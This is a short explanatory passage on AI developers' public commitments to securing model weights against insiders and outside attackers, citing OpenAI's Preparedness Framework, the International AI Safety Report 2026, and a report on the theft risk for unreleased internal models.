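AI companies' public positions on security vary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to securing weights against insiders and cybercrime syndicates, while others had made no public security commitments. A commitment is only modest evidence of good security, since outsiders can rarely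 check whether a company has met it.

Companies also use some models internally that they have not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that stealing one is probably no easier than stealing a public model, and possibly harder. If an insider did take one, the owner might find it harder to spot in a competitor's product, because outsiders would never have seen the original's answers and only the owner could compare the two.
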